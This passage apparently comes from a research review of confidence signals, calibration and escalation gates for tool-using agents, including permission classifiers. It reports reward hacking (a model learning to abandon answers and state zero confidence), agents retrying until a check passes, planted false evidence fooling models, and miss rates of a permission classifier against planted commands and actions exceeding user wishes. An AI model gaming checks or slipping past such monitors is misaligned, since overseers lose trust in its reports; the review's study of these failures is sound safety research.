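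For the refund agent, the second model could answer "Is this call correct?", with the probability of "yes" as the score. It could instead score how likely each argument value is, such as the amount or the card. A variation subtracts how likely the value would be without the customer's request:

request score = log P(value | everything) − log P(value | request withheld)

This removes credit for values to which the model would assign a high probability in any refund. The model can also compare the chosen function with similar ones, such as "refund" with "exchange".

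The table shows AUROCs for several sets of tool-calling tasks, with Qwen3-32B as the second model. The names of the agents' models are not public.

| Benchmark | Where the error usually lies | Yes-or-no verdict | Likelihood of the values | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | the run as a whole | 0.894 | not defined | 0.788 |
| BFCL, basic tasks | the action as a whole | 0.733 | 0.633 | 0.703 |
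| NESTFUL | argument values | 0.594 | 0.643 | 0.620 |
| BFCL, missing information | argument values | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.528 |
| BFCL, missing function | choice of function | 0.592 | not defined | 0.624 |

In the last row, comparing the function with its alternatives reached 0.681. The pattern is plausible because a yes-or-no verdict can detect a nonsensical action, but a wrong account number looks much like a right one. The likelihood of the argument values had a correlation of 0.41 with the share of correct arguments, compared with 0.02 for the verdict.

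Because an operator seldom knows in advance where the next error will be, Zhao and colleagues suggest averaging the signals' rankings. The average's AUROC was never more than 0.019 below that of the best choice for each kind of task, while the verdict or the likelihood alone could be 0.17 or more below it. Averaging needs some labelled data, however, because wrong values can have a higher likelihood than right ones. For example, a common default value may look more probable than the unusual value that the task requires. The request score might also be misleading for the $990 refund, because "credit card" is a very likely value when the customer has asked for it, even though the policy forbids it.

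The approach also can't score a call the agent never made. It failed on τ²-bench, where many errors are omissions.

Zhao and colleagues also showed the score to an agent along with each tool result. On tasks that turn requests into shell commands, the success rate rose from 39.9% to 51.8%, clearly more than it did with a random number in place of the score. On AppWorld it rose from 59.5% to 73.1%, but a random number worked equally well, so that gain can't have come from the information in the score. One difference between the tasks is that failed code on AppWorld mostly produces an error message, while half of the wrong shell commands produced none.

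### When a score mostly measures length

If an agent reports 0.95 confidence at every step, the product of its reports is 0.77 after five steps and 0.36 after twenty. The reports contain no information about how the run is going, but their product ranks every shorter run above every longer one. If longer runs fail more often, the product will still have a good AUROC.

Lin and colleagues therefore compare confidence scores with a simple step counter. In their first experiment, published in August 2026, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps each. At every step it stated its confidence in the current action and the probability that its final answer would be right. Across all 954 steps, the stated probability for the final answer had an AUROC of 0.591. The running product of the action confidences reached 0.630, even though two thirds of the runs had exactly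 three steps, which left it little variation in length to exploit. Lin and colleagues conclude from three experiments, with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, that stated confidence doesn't consistently beat the counter.

During a run, the step counter has to use only the steps taken so far. Twelve of the 300 runs never gave an answer and counted as failures, so a run's final length partly reveals its outcome. After a run has ended, its length is legitimate evidence and takes no extra work to collect, so a score that needs more computation should be tested for whether it adds anything. Bouchard and Chauhan's reruns barely beat a preference for short conversations. On AppWorld, the second model's verdict beat a length baseline, but the agent's own stated confidence did not.

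The same doubt applies to other scores. TRACER's highest-step term can rise but never fall as a conversation gets longer, and its published comparison has no length baseline. A claim graph multiplies the scores of its claims, so its estimate falls as a task requires more of them. If every claim scores 0.95, a task with three claims gets 0.86 and one with ten gets 0.60. The estimate may therefore partly reflect the size of the task. Multiplying individual token probabilities can shrink the estimate even further. When King and colleagues tried it on agents' actions, nearly every estimate was zero because the actions were long.

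Whether a score works can depend on the rule for combining steps. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on retail tasks, Tayebati and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.707 by taking the largest warning score at each step, but 0.500, no better than chance, by multiplying the same signals. A result for "step-level uncertainty" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the combination rule.

### Why stated confidence did well in one study and badly in others

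In *Last Step Matters*, the confidence agents stated at their final step averaged an AUROC of 0.85 across five models and three benchmarks. This seems to contradict the weak results elsewhere.

| Study | Models | Tasks | When the model gave its confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Last Step Matters* | five open-weight models, 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters | web research and expert questions | final step | 0.74 to 0.92 |
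| *Last Step Matters* | the same five | the same, longer runs only | halfway | 0.60 on average |
| *Last Step Matters* | GLM-4.7 and two Qwen3.5 models | command-line tasks | final step | 0.79 to 0.87 |
| Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | HotpotQA | every step, pooled | 0.59 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | after the run, by a separate reviewer | 0.51 to 0.58 |
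| King and colleagues | Qwen-3.8 27B judging other models | coding, office and skill tasks | after the run | 0.60 to 0.66 |

Much of the gap between the first study's results and those of Lin and colleagues comes from when confidence was measured. Their figure pools every step, and most steps come before the agent has an answer. Halfway through a run, the models in *Last Step Matters* did no better. Research agents often abandon a line of search. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 87% of runs contained an explicit change of direction, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence in a lead that the agent later drops is a poor guide to whether the final answer is correct. By the last step, confidence was 15 points above its earlier average in correct runs and 6 points below it in incorrect ones.

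A coding agent's doubts in the middle of a run can be just as uninformative. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more in runs that later succeeded than in runs that failed.

But timing can't explain why reviewers of finished patches did so badly, though the type of task may. An agent that finds a candidate answer to a web-search question can check it against each clue, whereas a patch can look right and still fail tests that the reviewer never sees. Being able to run code or commands may matter even more. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read code, while the agents in the command-line tasks saw the output of every command, and those agents' final confidence ranked runs well. No study has varied only this factor, so the explanation is tentative.

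The age of the models seems less important. Lin and colleagues warn that their first experiment used a model from 2024, but the much newer models in Kaddour and colleagues' study ranked their finished work no better. In *Last Step Matters*, the same models went from 0.60 to 0.85 within a run.

Some of the conflict comes only from using different metrics. The final confidence that ranked runs so well was also badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.34. Lin and colleagues also used a harder test, whether confidence beats a step counter and not just chance, while the main comparison in *Last Step Matters* includes no step counter. Its 0.85 also comes from ranking runs of different questions against each other, so part of that score could reflect the agent's ability to recognise easy questions.

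Final confidence can still help decide which finished runs to redo. When *Last Step Matters* treated a final confidence below 0.8 as a sign of failure, 95% of the flagged runs had failed, and these made up 46% of all failures. With the same threshold at the halfway point, 68% of flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs. Restarting runs that ended with low confidence also gave more correct answers than interrupting runs partway, for a similar number of steps.

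A research agent can start again because searching the web changes nothing. The refund agent's payment normally goes out before its final step, so the shop could use final confidence only if it held the payment until the agent had finished everything else. On τ²-bench, the closest of these benchmarks to the refund agent's work, self-reported confidence was sometimes worse than guessing.

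## Experiments that change the evidence or the tools

Published studies suggest that agents judge their own work better when they can run code, but those studies also differ in their models and tasks, which could also explain the result. An experiment can test the cause more directly by changing the tool, the evidence or the training and measuring the effect on confidence.

### Search and code

In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (January 2026), Xuan, Zeng and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three set-ups. It answered from memory, with a tool described in its prompt, and with the same tool after reinforcement learning (training by reward) to use it. The tool was a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics problems, some from AIME, a hard US school competition. For a fair comparison, they averaged confidence only over the questions that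 the model got wrong in all three set-ups. Each cell gives the accuracy on all questions, then the mean confidence on those shared errors.

| Tool and benchmark | No tool | Tool, prompt only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 15.5%, 0.879 | 34.3%, 0.901 | 43.1%, 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 18.7%, 0.859 | 22.4%, 0.911 | 27.4%, 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 12.2%, 0.968 | 4.4%, 0.915 | 18.2%, 0.868 |
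| Code, AIME 2025 | 15.7%, 0.968 | 5.8%, 0.904 | 19.8%, 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 63.4%, 0.971 | 48.6%, 0.913 | 77.0%, 0.890 |

The model became more confident in its wrong answers when it used search and less confident in them when it used code. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search usually returns some text, and a model can wrongly assume that the text contains the answer. For example, the refund agent's search will return a page about refunds whether or not that page covers gift cards.

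However, the experiment always pairs search with factual questions and code with mathematics, so it can't show how running code would affect confidence in a factual answer. The interpreter also lowered the untrained model's accuracy, so some of its lost confidence may come from difficulty using the tool. That can't explain the result for the trained model, which was more accurate but still less confident. Because the measure leaves out correct answers, it doesn't show whether confidence became a better or worse guide to which answers are correct.

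One model with 3 billion parameters is weak evidence for a general claim about tools. Even with code, its mean confidence in wrong answers never fell below 0.86, which is far too high to signal an error. Larger and newer models in *Blind Spots* were also overconfident about command-line tasks, where an agent gets plenty of feedback. Feedback probably helps, but it doesn't eliminate overconfidence.

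### A reward for honest confidence

Xuan and colleagues then tried to train the overconfidence away. They started with a reward based on the Brier score, where q is the confidence the model states:

- right answer: 1 − (1 − q)²
- wrong answer: −q²

An answer with a stated confidence of zero earns nothing, whether it is right or wrong. A model can therefore avoid every penalty by giving bad answers and stating zero confidence in them. The reward also gives the model little incentive to improve on hard questions. If a calibrated model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward is p², so raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03.

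Their alternative keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers apart:

- right answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

A right answer now earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If both weights are 1, going from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.13. Stating the true probability still earns the most on average only if the weights are equal. If β₁ were twice β₂, a model with a 50% chance of being right would do best by stating 67%.

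Each cell below gives the accuracy, ECE and AUROC of search agents after training. None of them trained on questions from SimpleQA Verified.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary reward | Brier reward | Separated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 43.1%, 0.53, 0.60 | 22.3%, 0.09, 0.94 | 45.5%, 0.30, 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SimpleQA Verified | 34.8%, 0.61, 0.70 | 21.2%, 0.03, 0.98 | 36.6%, 0.19, 0.76 |
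| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 61.1%, 0.36, 0.56 | 65.2%, 0.22, 0.69 | 69.3%, 0.24, 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA Verified | 40.7%, 0.44, 0.78 | 24.4%, 0.05, 0.94 | 40.9%, 0.15, 0.84 |

The Brier reward halved the 3B model's accuracy on Natural Questions, even though it made the model nearly ideal by ECE and AUROC. The model's ECE and Brier score there were both 0.091, and the two are equal when a model states only 0% or 100% confidence. It had probably learned to give up on many questions it could have answered and to report zero confidence when it did. Xuan and colleagues call this reward hacking, or earning a reward without doing what the reward was for.

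The separated reward avoided this but improved calibration less. An ECE of 0.30 is still poor, and a correction fitted to past answers might have matched it. Xuan and colleagues compared their method only with a correction of fixed strength. However, their training improved the ranking of answers, which that kind of correction can't do. The training also helped the 3B model with the code interpreter, but the ECE on AIME 2024 fell only from 0.69 to 0.57. All the trained models had between 3 and 7 billion parameters, so we don't know how well the reward would work on a frontier model.

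### Planting false or useless evidence

If confidence tracked the evidence, a contradictory passage should lower it. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage containing the right answer and two passages generated by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the generated passages supported a wrong answer, average confidence stayed about the same, while the models' ECE rose by 31.6% and 35.1%. When the generated passages were irrelevant, or on topic but unhelpful, average confidence rose. AUROC fell in every condition.

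Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by training models on about 2,000 examples in which the model first judges whether each passage answers the question and whether the passages agree. For Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the average ECE from 0.41 to 0.27, compared with 0.35 after training on the same answers and confidence values without the judgments. Under one of their rules, the model relies on its memory when passages conflict. That may work for trivia, but the refund agent has no memory of this shop's policy and needs to find out which page is current.

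Planted evidence can also change what an agent does while its stated probabilities change little. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (August 2026) asked 12 frontier models whether an asset's price would be higher by a future date, which is close to a coin toss. A model could give a probability, search the web, or decline because nobody can know. The models gave a probability 6.5% of the time when shown only the question and 54.0% of the time when also shown a professional-looking panel of market indicators. The average distance of those probabilities from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points.

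Aggarwal then replaced every number on the panel with the same asset's figures from another date. On a separate set of 24 events, the models gave a probability 36.8% of the time with this false panel, 37.6% with the real one and 24.5% with a shorter real one. Three Claude models accounted for nearly all of the effect. Most of the other models answered either almost every time or never.

A forecast of 52% is not much of a mistake, because it is so close to even odds. When Aggarwal counted only forecasts at least 15 percentage points from 50%, the 54.0% fell to 7.5%. This suggests that the panel mostly made models willing to answer, without making them confident. The difference matters less if a system acts on any answer it gets. Telling the models to decide first whether the question was knowable cut the 54.0% to 10.2%, while an equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 47.6%.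 Aggarwal also trained a 3B model to decline unknowable questions, mostly using examples about dice and coins. The model declined them reliably except when the required response format left no room for reasoning.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026) planted misleading documents at different stages of research agents' work and found that even limited exposure to them could lead to a false conclusion in the final report. Adding more of these documents did not consistently make this more likely, and their rank in the search results had little effect. The apparent authority of the source did matter, which is a problem for any grounding check that trusts a passage because of who seems to have published it.

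### Doubts that disappear between steps

Suppose the refund agent looks up the customer's order and finds two tablets, one bought with a gift card and one with a credit card. It picks the second and passes "payment method: credit card" to the step that prepares the refund. That field looks the same whether the agent was sure or was nearly guessing. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) describes how doubt can get lost like this in a search query, a tool result, a choice of evidence or a final answer. In one example, the question is where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search finds two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the summary passed to the next step mentions only Zimmer and Germany.

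They also measured how much information about a model's uncertainty is kept when its output is passed on. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered each question 20 times with web search, and a classifier used the information passed on to predict whether those answers had varied a lot. Its AUROC was 0.62 with only the answer, 0.67 with an added uncertainty score, 0.79 with a written description of the uncertainty and 0.87 with the model's internal activations. These figures measure how well the classifier detected variation, not error. Most developers can't pass activations between components, but they can pass a written description of what was doubtful, which in this experiment kept much more of the information about variation than a score did.

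Larger agents also drop doubts that they have already put into words. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (October 2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, gave agents questions that their underlying models had confidently answered wrongly from memory, so good evidence would contradict what the model believed. A GPT-5 judge scored three behaviours:

- **Noticing:** before its final message, the agent names a specific conflict or missing fact. The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both misses and false alarms on other questions.
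- **Following up:** after noticing, the agent makes another tool call and finishes without repeating any call exactly.
- **Telling the user:** when its answer is wrong, the agent's final message names a specific conflict or alternative. "I may be wrong" doesn't count.

The table shows some of the results on BrowseComp, on GAIA and on MoNaCo, whose questions draw on many documents.

| Agent and benchmark | Accuracy | Noticing (F1) | Following up | Telling the user |
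|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, BrowseComp | 55.2% | 90.0 | 37.9% | 0% |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, MoNaCo | 8.3% | 33.7 | 37.8% | 13.9% |
| ToolOrchestra with an 8B Nemotron model, BrowseComp | 8.3% | 32.2 | 59.3% | 41.0% |
| ToolOrchestra with an 8B Nemotron model, MoNaCo | 30.2% | 37.8 | 8.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5, GAIA | 51.0% | 0 | none noticed | 0% |

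On BrowseComp, Claude Code noticed most of the conflicts, but none of its roughly 50 wrong answers mentioned one. Users therefore can't assume that an agent's evidence was consistent just because its answer mentions no conflict. The follow-up rates are probably too low, because a single repeated call disqualifies a run. The zero for GPT-5 may be partly due to hidden reasoning that the judge couldn't read.

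Sun and colleagues then added a paragraph to the prompt asking agents to name unresolved conflicts. On MoNaCo, the share of wrong answers with a specific admission rose from 1.6% to 60.7% for GPT-5 and from 13.9% to 60.8% for Claude Code. Accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2% for GPT-5 and from 8.3% to 3.7% for Claude Code, but they didn't test whether these drops could be due to chance. On BrowseComp, Claude Code's share of wrong answers with a specific admission reached only 3.9%, so the prompt is not a reliable fix.

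The labels are also noisy. On a deliberately hard sample, the judge agreed with the majority of three people on 70% of the noticing labels and 72% of the labels for telling the user. Pairs of people agreed on 76% and 85%, respectively.

### Deciding whether to search again

A developer could have an agent search again whenever its confidence in an answer is low. In *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, Chhikara (August 2026) recorded the answers and stated confidence of three models, first with no evidence and then after each of three batches of passages. Chhikara could then replay the recordings under a fixed rule, in which the agent answers if its confidence is at least 0.7 and otherwise takes the next batch. If its confidence is still below 0.7 after the third batch, it withholds the answer.

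One replay used the stated confidence, and the other used the same confidence corrected with a curve that Chhikara had fitted to answers given without evidence. Both replays used the same answers and passages, so any difference came from the confidence values. Each cell in the middle columns gives the share of all questions answered correctly, the accuracy of the answers given, and the coverage. The last column gives the accuracy of always taking all three batches and answering.

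| Model and benchmark | Stated confidence | Corrected confidence | Always three batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 71%, 71%, 100% | 79%, 89%, 89% | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 46%, 50%, 91% | 29%, 80%, 36% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 61%, 61%, 100% | 76%, 80%, 95% | 88% |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 42%, 44%, 95% | 39%, 60%, 65% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 42%, 42%, 100% | 46%, 83%, 56% | 83% |
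| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 16%, 16%, 100% | 3%, 46%, 7% | 55% |

The correction improved the accuracy of the answers the agents gave in all six cases. But on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts, the agents withheld so many answers that they got fewer questions right overall. Mistral Small 4 withheld 93% of its answers there, and at least half of the withheld answers were right.

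This happened because the curve corrects for the overconfidence that models show without evidence. After three batches, the models were right much more often, so the same correction made their confidence too low. For Mistral Small 4, the correction cut the ECE from 0.44 to 0.03 before any search but raised it from 0.15 to 0.23 after the third batch. Checking calibration at each checkpoint, as Lin and colleagues require, would reveal the problem.

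Without the correction, the models were better calibrated after three batches than before any search. Chhikara's batches included the passages that the benchmarks mark as containing the evidence, so accuracy caught up with confidence. A live search engine would often return worse material. The result is compatible with Xuan and colleagues' finding that search inflates confidence, because they looked only at wrong answers.

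Low confidence in the current answer also only weakly predicts whether another search will help. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (July 2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 give provisional answers to 3,000 questions and state their confidence. Retrieval improved the answer in 35% of cases, and low confidence predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.628.

Retrieving only when confidence was low still gave slightly better answers on average. On a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with the expected answer, the models scored 0.483 with this method, 0.467 when they always retrieved, 0.459 when they retrieved for the same number of randomly chosen questions, and 0.401 without retrieval. However, some of the 0.016 gain over always retrieving did not come from choosing when to retrieve. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-5.5's confidence was low enough to trigger retrieval for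 every question, yet it scored 0.015 higher when it gave a provisional answer first than when it retrieved straight away. The method retrieved 20% fewer passages but used 28% more tokens because of the provisional answers.

### When an agent works to pass the check

A check can lose its value even if nobody plants false evidence, because the agent can keep trying until it passes. Suppose the refund agent gets 70% of requests right and 30% wrong, and redrafting never changes which ones. A grounding check passes 90% of right drafts and 20% of wrong ones, and its errors are independent from one draft to the next. If the agent gets one attempt, 91% of the replies that pass are right. If it gets up to five attempts, nearly all the right replies pass, but so do 67% of the wrong ones, and the share of passing replies that are right falls to 78%. With unlimited attempts, every reply eventually passes,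 so passing no longer helps distinguish right replies from wrong ones.

Training can have a stronger effect because it rewards any behavior that passes the check, so a model can learn to use that check's particular weaknesses. For example, the 3B model learned to fail and report zero confidence, and the simulated customer in *PROBE* learned to exploit a judge's misreading of a confirmation rule.

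Someone can also refine false evidence until it convinces a model. In *The Facade of Truth* (January 2026), GPT-5 recognised 95.3% of the hardest set of false claims when it saw no evidence for them, and 99.0% when it saw basic fabricated evidence. Its accuracy fell to 38.8% after one round of refining the fabrications and to 24.6% after five. A test that used only the basic fabrications would have missed this vulnerability.

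An error rate measured before this kind of pressure is therefore weak evidence of the error rate afterwards, so someone has to measure it again on the agent's new output. The pressure is another reason for Rhodes's requirement that a check read facts the agent can't alter, such as the shop's payment record.

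## Trials of escalation rules and records from deployed agents

A shop can use a confidence or risk signal to decide whether its agent issues a refund or sends the request to a person. An error in the signal can then cause a wrong payment or an unnecessary review. Researchers have tested several such escalation rules, mostly on benchmarks, and companies have published some figures from deployed agents.

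### How sure a model has to be before it acts

Language models that decide for themselves whether to escalate differ widely in how sure they must be to act without escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (April 2026) had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a hotel guest cancelled a booking. Each case included a hint about the accuracy of a simple rule, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After making its prediction, the model either acted on it or escalated to a person. A model's implicit threshold is the stated accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

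Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini but 91% for GPT-5-nano, and 56% for Qwen3.5-9B but 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, it was above 100%, which means the fitted line predicts mostly escalations even when the hint is always right.

None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models were given no information about costs. If a review costs $5, the cost rule gives a threshold of 53% for a refund of about $11 and 91% for one of about $56. If a shop replaces GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, refunds that it used to review could therefore be issued without review, even though nobody changed a rule.

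DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. These estimates averaged 76% to 97%, depending on the model, while actual accuracy averaged 75% to 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated, with an average estimate of 80% and actual accuracy of 78%, but only because its errors cancelled out. Its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

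They then told two models that a wrong action carries four times the penalty of a review, so the best threshold is 75%. The table shows how often each model's choice matched that threshold. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition.

| Intervention | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost information | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
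| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better than either. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected cost of acting, and compare it with the cost of a review. The model then chose correctly almost every time, even on film recommendations, which weren't in its training examples. But without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure and its score fell to about 84%. It had learned to apply the cost rule to a known probability, which a line of code could also do, so the shop would still need a good estimate of that probability.

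### How many answers a gate can pass

*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) measured how many answers can skip review if those answers must reach a set accuracy. The answers came from Gemma 2 2B, a small 2024 model, and about 98% were to questions from SQuAD, where a supplied passage contains the answer. The model got 81% right. The paper's own method is a linear classifier, trained on about 75,000 graded answers, that estimates the chance that an answer is correct from the model's internal state at the end of the answer.

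The last three columns give the share of answers that each score could pass at the target accuracy. The unfamiliar datasets are six question sets that the classifiers had not trained on.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Passed at 90% | Passed at 95% | Passed at 95%, unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the internal state | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 20.7% |
| Classifier reading only the text (random forest) | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 0.3% |
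| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Laya, a model specialised for decisions | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| The same 2B model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model's stated confidence was among the best calibrated scores but was useless as a gate. It took only eight values, mostly near the model's overall success rate, so it behaved much like the flat score in the ten hand-scored runs. The classifier that uses the internal state had one of the worst ECEs because its estimates were too low. Platt scaling cut its ECE to 0.006.

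The 95% is an average over every answer that passes, so answers close to the threshold are less reliable. Lowering the target from 95% to 90% lets the best classifier pass another 23% of all answers, but by these figures only about 77% of the extra answers are right. If refunds are $20 and a review costs $5, passing these extra answers would barely save money. If refunds are much larger, it would lose money, even with an average accuracy of 90%.

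On the unfamiliar datasets, Gemma answered only 65% of the questions correctly. The best classifier still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of the answers that passed fell from 95% to 88%, so their error rate more than doubled. The 20.7% in the table comes from choosing a new threshold with the correct answers known. To do the same for a new kind of request, a shop would first have to label some cases.

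All of this evidence comes from one small model answering questions. A larger model might state its confidence more usefully, as some research agents did at the end of their runs.

Another trial, *Stable Decision Routing in Agentic Financial AI via Self-Reported Uncertainty Signals*, measured how consistently a gate routed cases. The gate used a model's self-reported uncertainty to decide which of 300 synthetic credit applications should go to a person. The trial then altered the applications in four ways, from slight changes to adversarial ones. The gate's routing decisions changed 69% less often than those of simple rules with similar review rates. This result doesn't show whether the right applications reached a person, because a gate can make the same wrong decision every time. The paper states that its goal is controllable handoff, not calibration.

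### Handing over to a stronger model

Escalating to a stronger model is usually cheaper than escalating to a person, but the stronger model also makes mistakes. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tests a system in which Jev, a model specialised for choosing among fixed options, makes an agent's routine decisions. Qwen3.8-Max takes over when Jev's confidence is below a threshold or when a step requires writing text. The table covers 100 tasks in Wu and Lim's own simulator, which checks whether each decision is valid.

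| Threshold | Decisions Jev made alone | Invalid decisions among them | Tasks completed | Strong-model calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 0.40% | 95% | 1.12 |
| 0.7 | 62.9% | 0.45% | 91% | 1.30 |
| 0.8 | 51.4% | 0.49% | 91% | 1.93 |
| 0.9 | 46.8% | 0% | 88% | 2.18 |
| 0.95 | 43.9% | 0% | 88% | 2.30 |
| Qwen3.8-Max alone | none | none | 88% | 4.10 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 could prevent almost no errors, because at 0.5 Jev made only one invalid decision out of 251, and the agent recovered from it. The share of completed tasks fell by seven percentage points at the higher threshold. Some of that is noise, since a second run of Qwen3.8-Max alone changed the outcome of 15 tasks. Still, a stricter threshold isn't safer if it hands cases to a model that handles them no better.

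Jev's errors were mostly about whether to act at all. In a separate test of 1,440 decisions, it got all 720 decisions about retrieval, workflow and ordinary tool choice right, but only 51% of those about risk and 69% of those about whether to ask for clarification. On BFCL, it chose the right function 98.4% of the time but was right only 52% of the time about whether any function applied. Its wrong calls had an average confidence of 0.78, so a threshold of 0.7 would let many of them through. The refund agent's last step is this kind of decision, because the payment function is easy to choose but the agent must still decide whether to pay.

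Wu and Lim's system was also not clearly better than a simpler arrangement. On 60 tasks from τ²-bench, it completed 85% at about $0.06 per task, while Qwen3.8-Max alone completed 90% at $0.21. A cheap model that decided when to call Qwen3.8-Max completed 92% at $0.04. With so few tasks, these differences in success rate could be due to chance.

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar handover for agents that operate a computer. A small open-weight model starts the task, and Claude Opus 5 takes over if the small model's internal state looks more like its past failures than its past successes. Developers choose what share of tasks to hand over, so the score from this comparison only has to rank the tasks. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the system with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B as the small model completed 73.7% of tasks. The small model alone completed 37.4%. Opus 5 alone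 completed 72.9% and cost 24% more than the combined system. When the same share of tasks (about 64%) was handed over at random, the system completed 61.7%.

The signal behind this was weak. Its AUROC for detecting failure during a run was 0.61 and 0.58 for the two small models with published figures. About half of the 12-point gain over random handover probably comes from monitoring after the handover, which the random comparison did not include. The small model keeps checking every third step and can make Opus 5 reconsider an action. Without this monitoring, the system completed 67.9% of tasks, which still leaves a gain of about six points from choosing which tasks to hand over and when. Even a weak signal can therefore be worth using if a wrong handover only adds some computation.

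### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Agents in real use, unlike those on a benchmark, have no answer key to be scored against. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 interactive sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to an account of the study by Cosmic, a software company, the agent asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

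The pattern suggests that the agent responds to difficulty, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Many stops had little to do with doubt about the work. When Claude classified the reasons, 35% of stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, 12% were to ask for missing credentials or access, and only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

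Interruptions aren't a record of errors either. Users supplied missing technical context or a correction in about 32% of them, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate also depends on how people supervise the agent, as well as on how often it goes wrong. Experienced users interrupted in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, and let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20%. These figures don't include mistakes that no user noticed.

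### Permission classifiers in use

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for approval with a classifier that allows or blocks each action. Auto mode is now the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports three tests of the classifier, which then ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds two more tests, one with commands planted in the sessions of paid testers and one by Apollo Research, an AI safety company. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside stress test on tasks such as deleting old branches and cancelling jobs. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the results of that stress test.

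| Cases | What made an action dangerous | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by Anthropic staff | — | — | 0.4% |
| 52 real calls by Anthropic staff | someone refused the action or flagged it later | 17% | — |
| 1,000 synthetic calls | an attempt to leak data | 5.7% | — |
| 1,053 planted commands | the command was clearly dangerous | 11% | — |
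| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks | the attack's design | 7%, down from 12% | — |
| 253 actions, Ji and colleagues | a Claude Opus judge's verdict, with human checks | 81% | 19.8% |

The 17% figure is the closest to a measure of everyday mistakes, because it is based on real cases in which the agent went further than its user wanted. But there were only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only cases that somebody noticed. It leaves out, for example, any file deletion that nobody objected to or flagged, and a classifier may well miss the same subtle cases that people miss.

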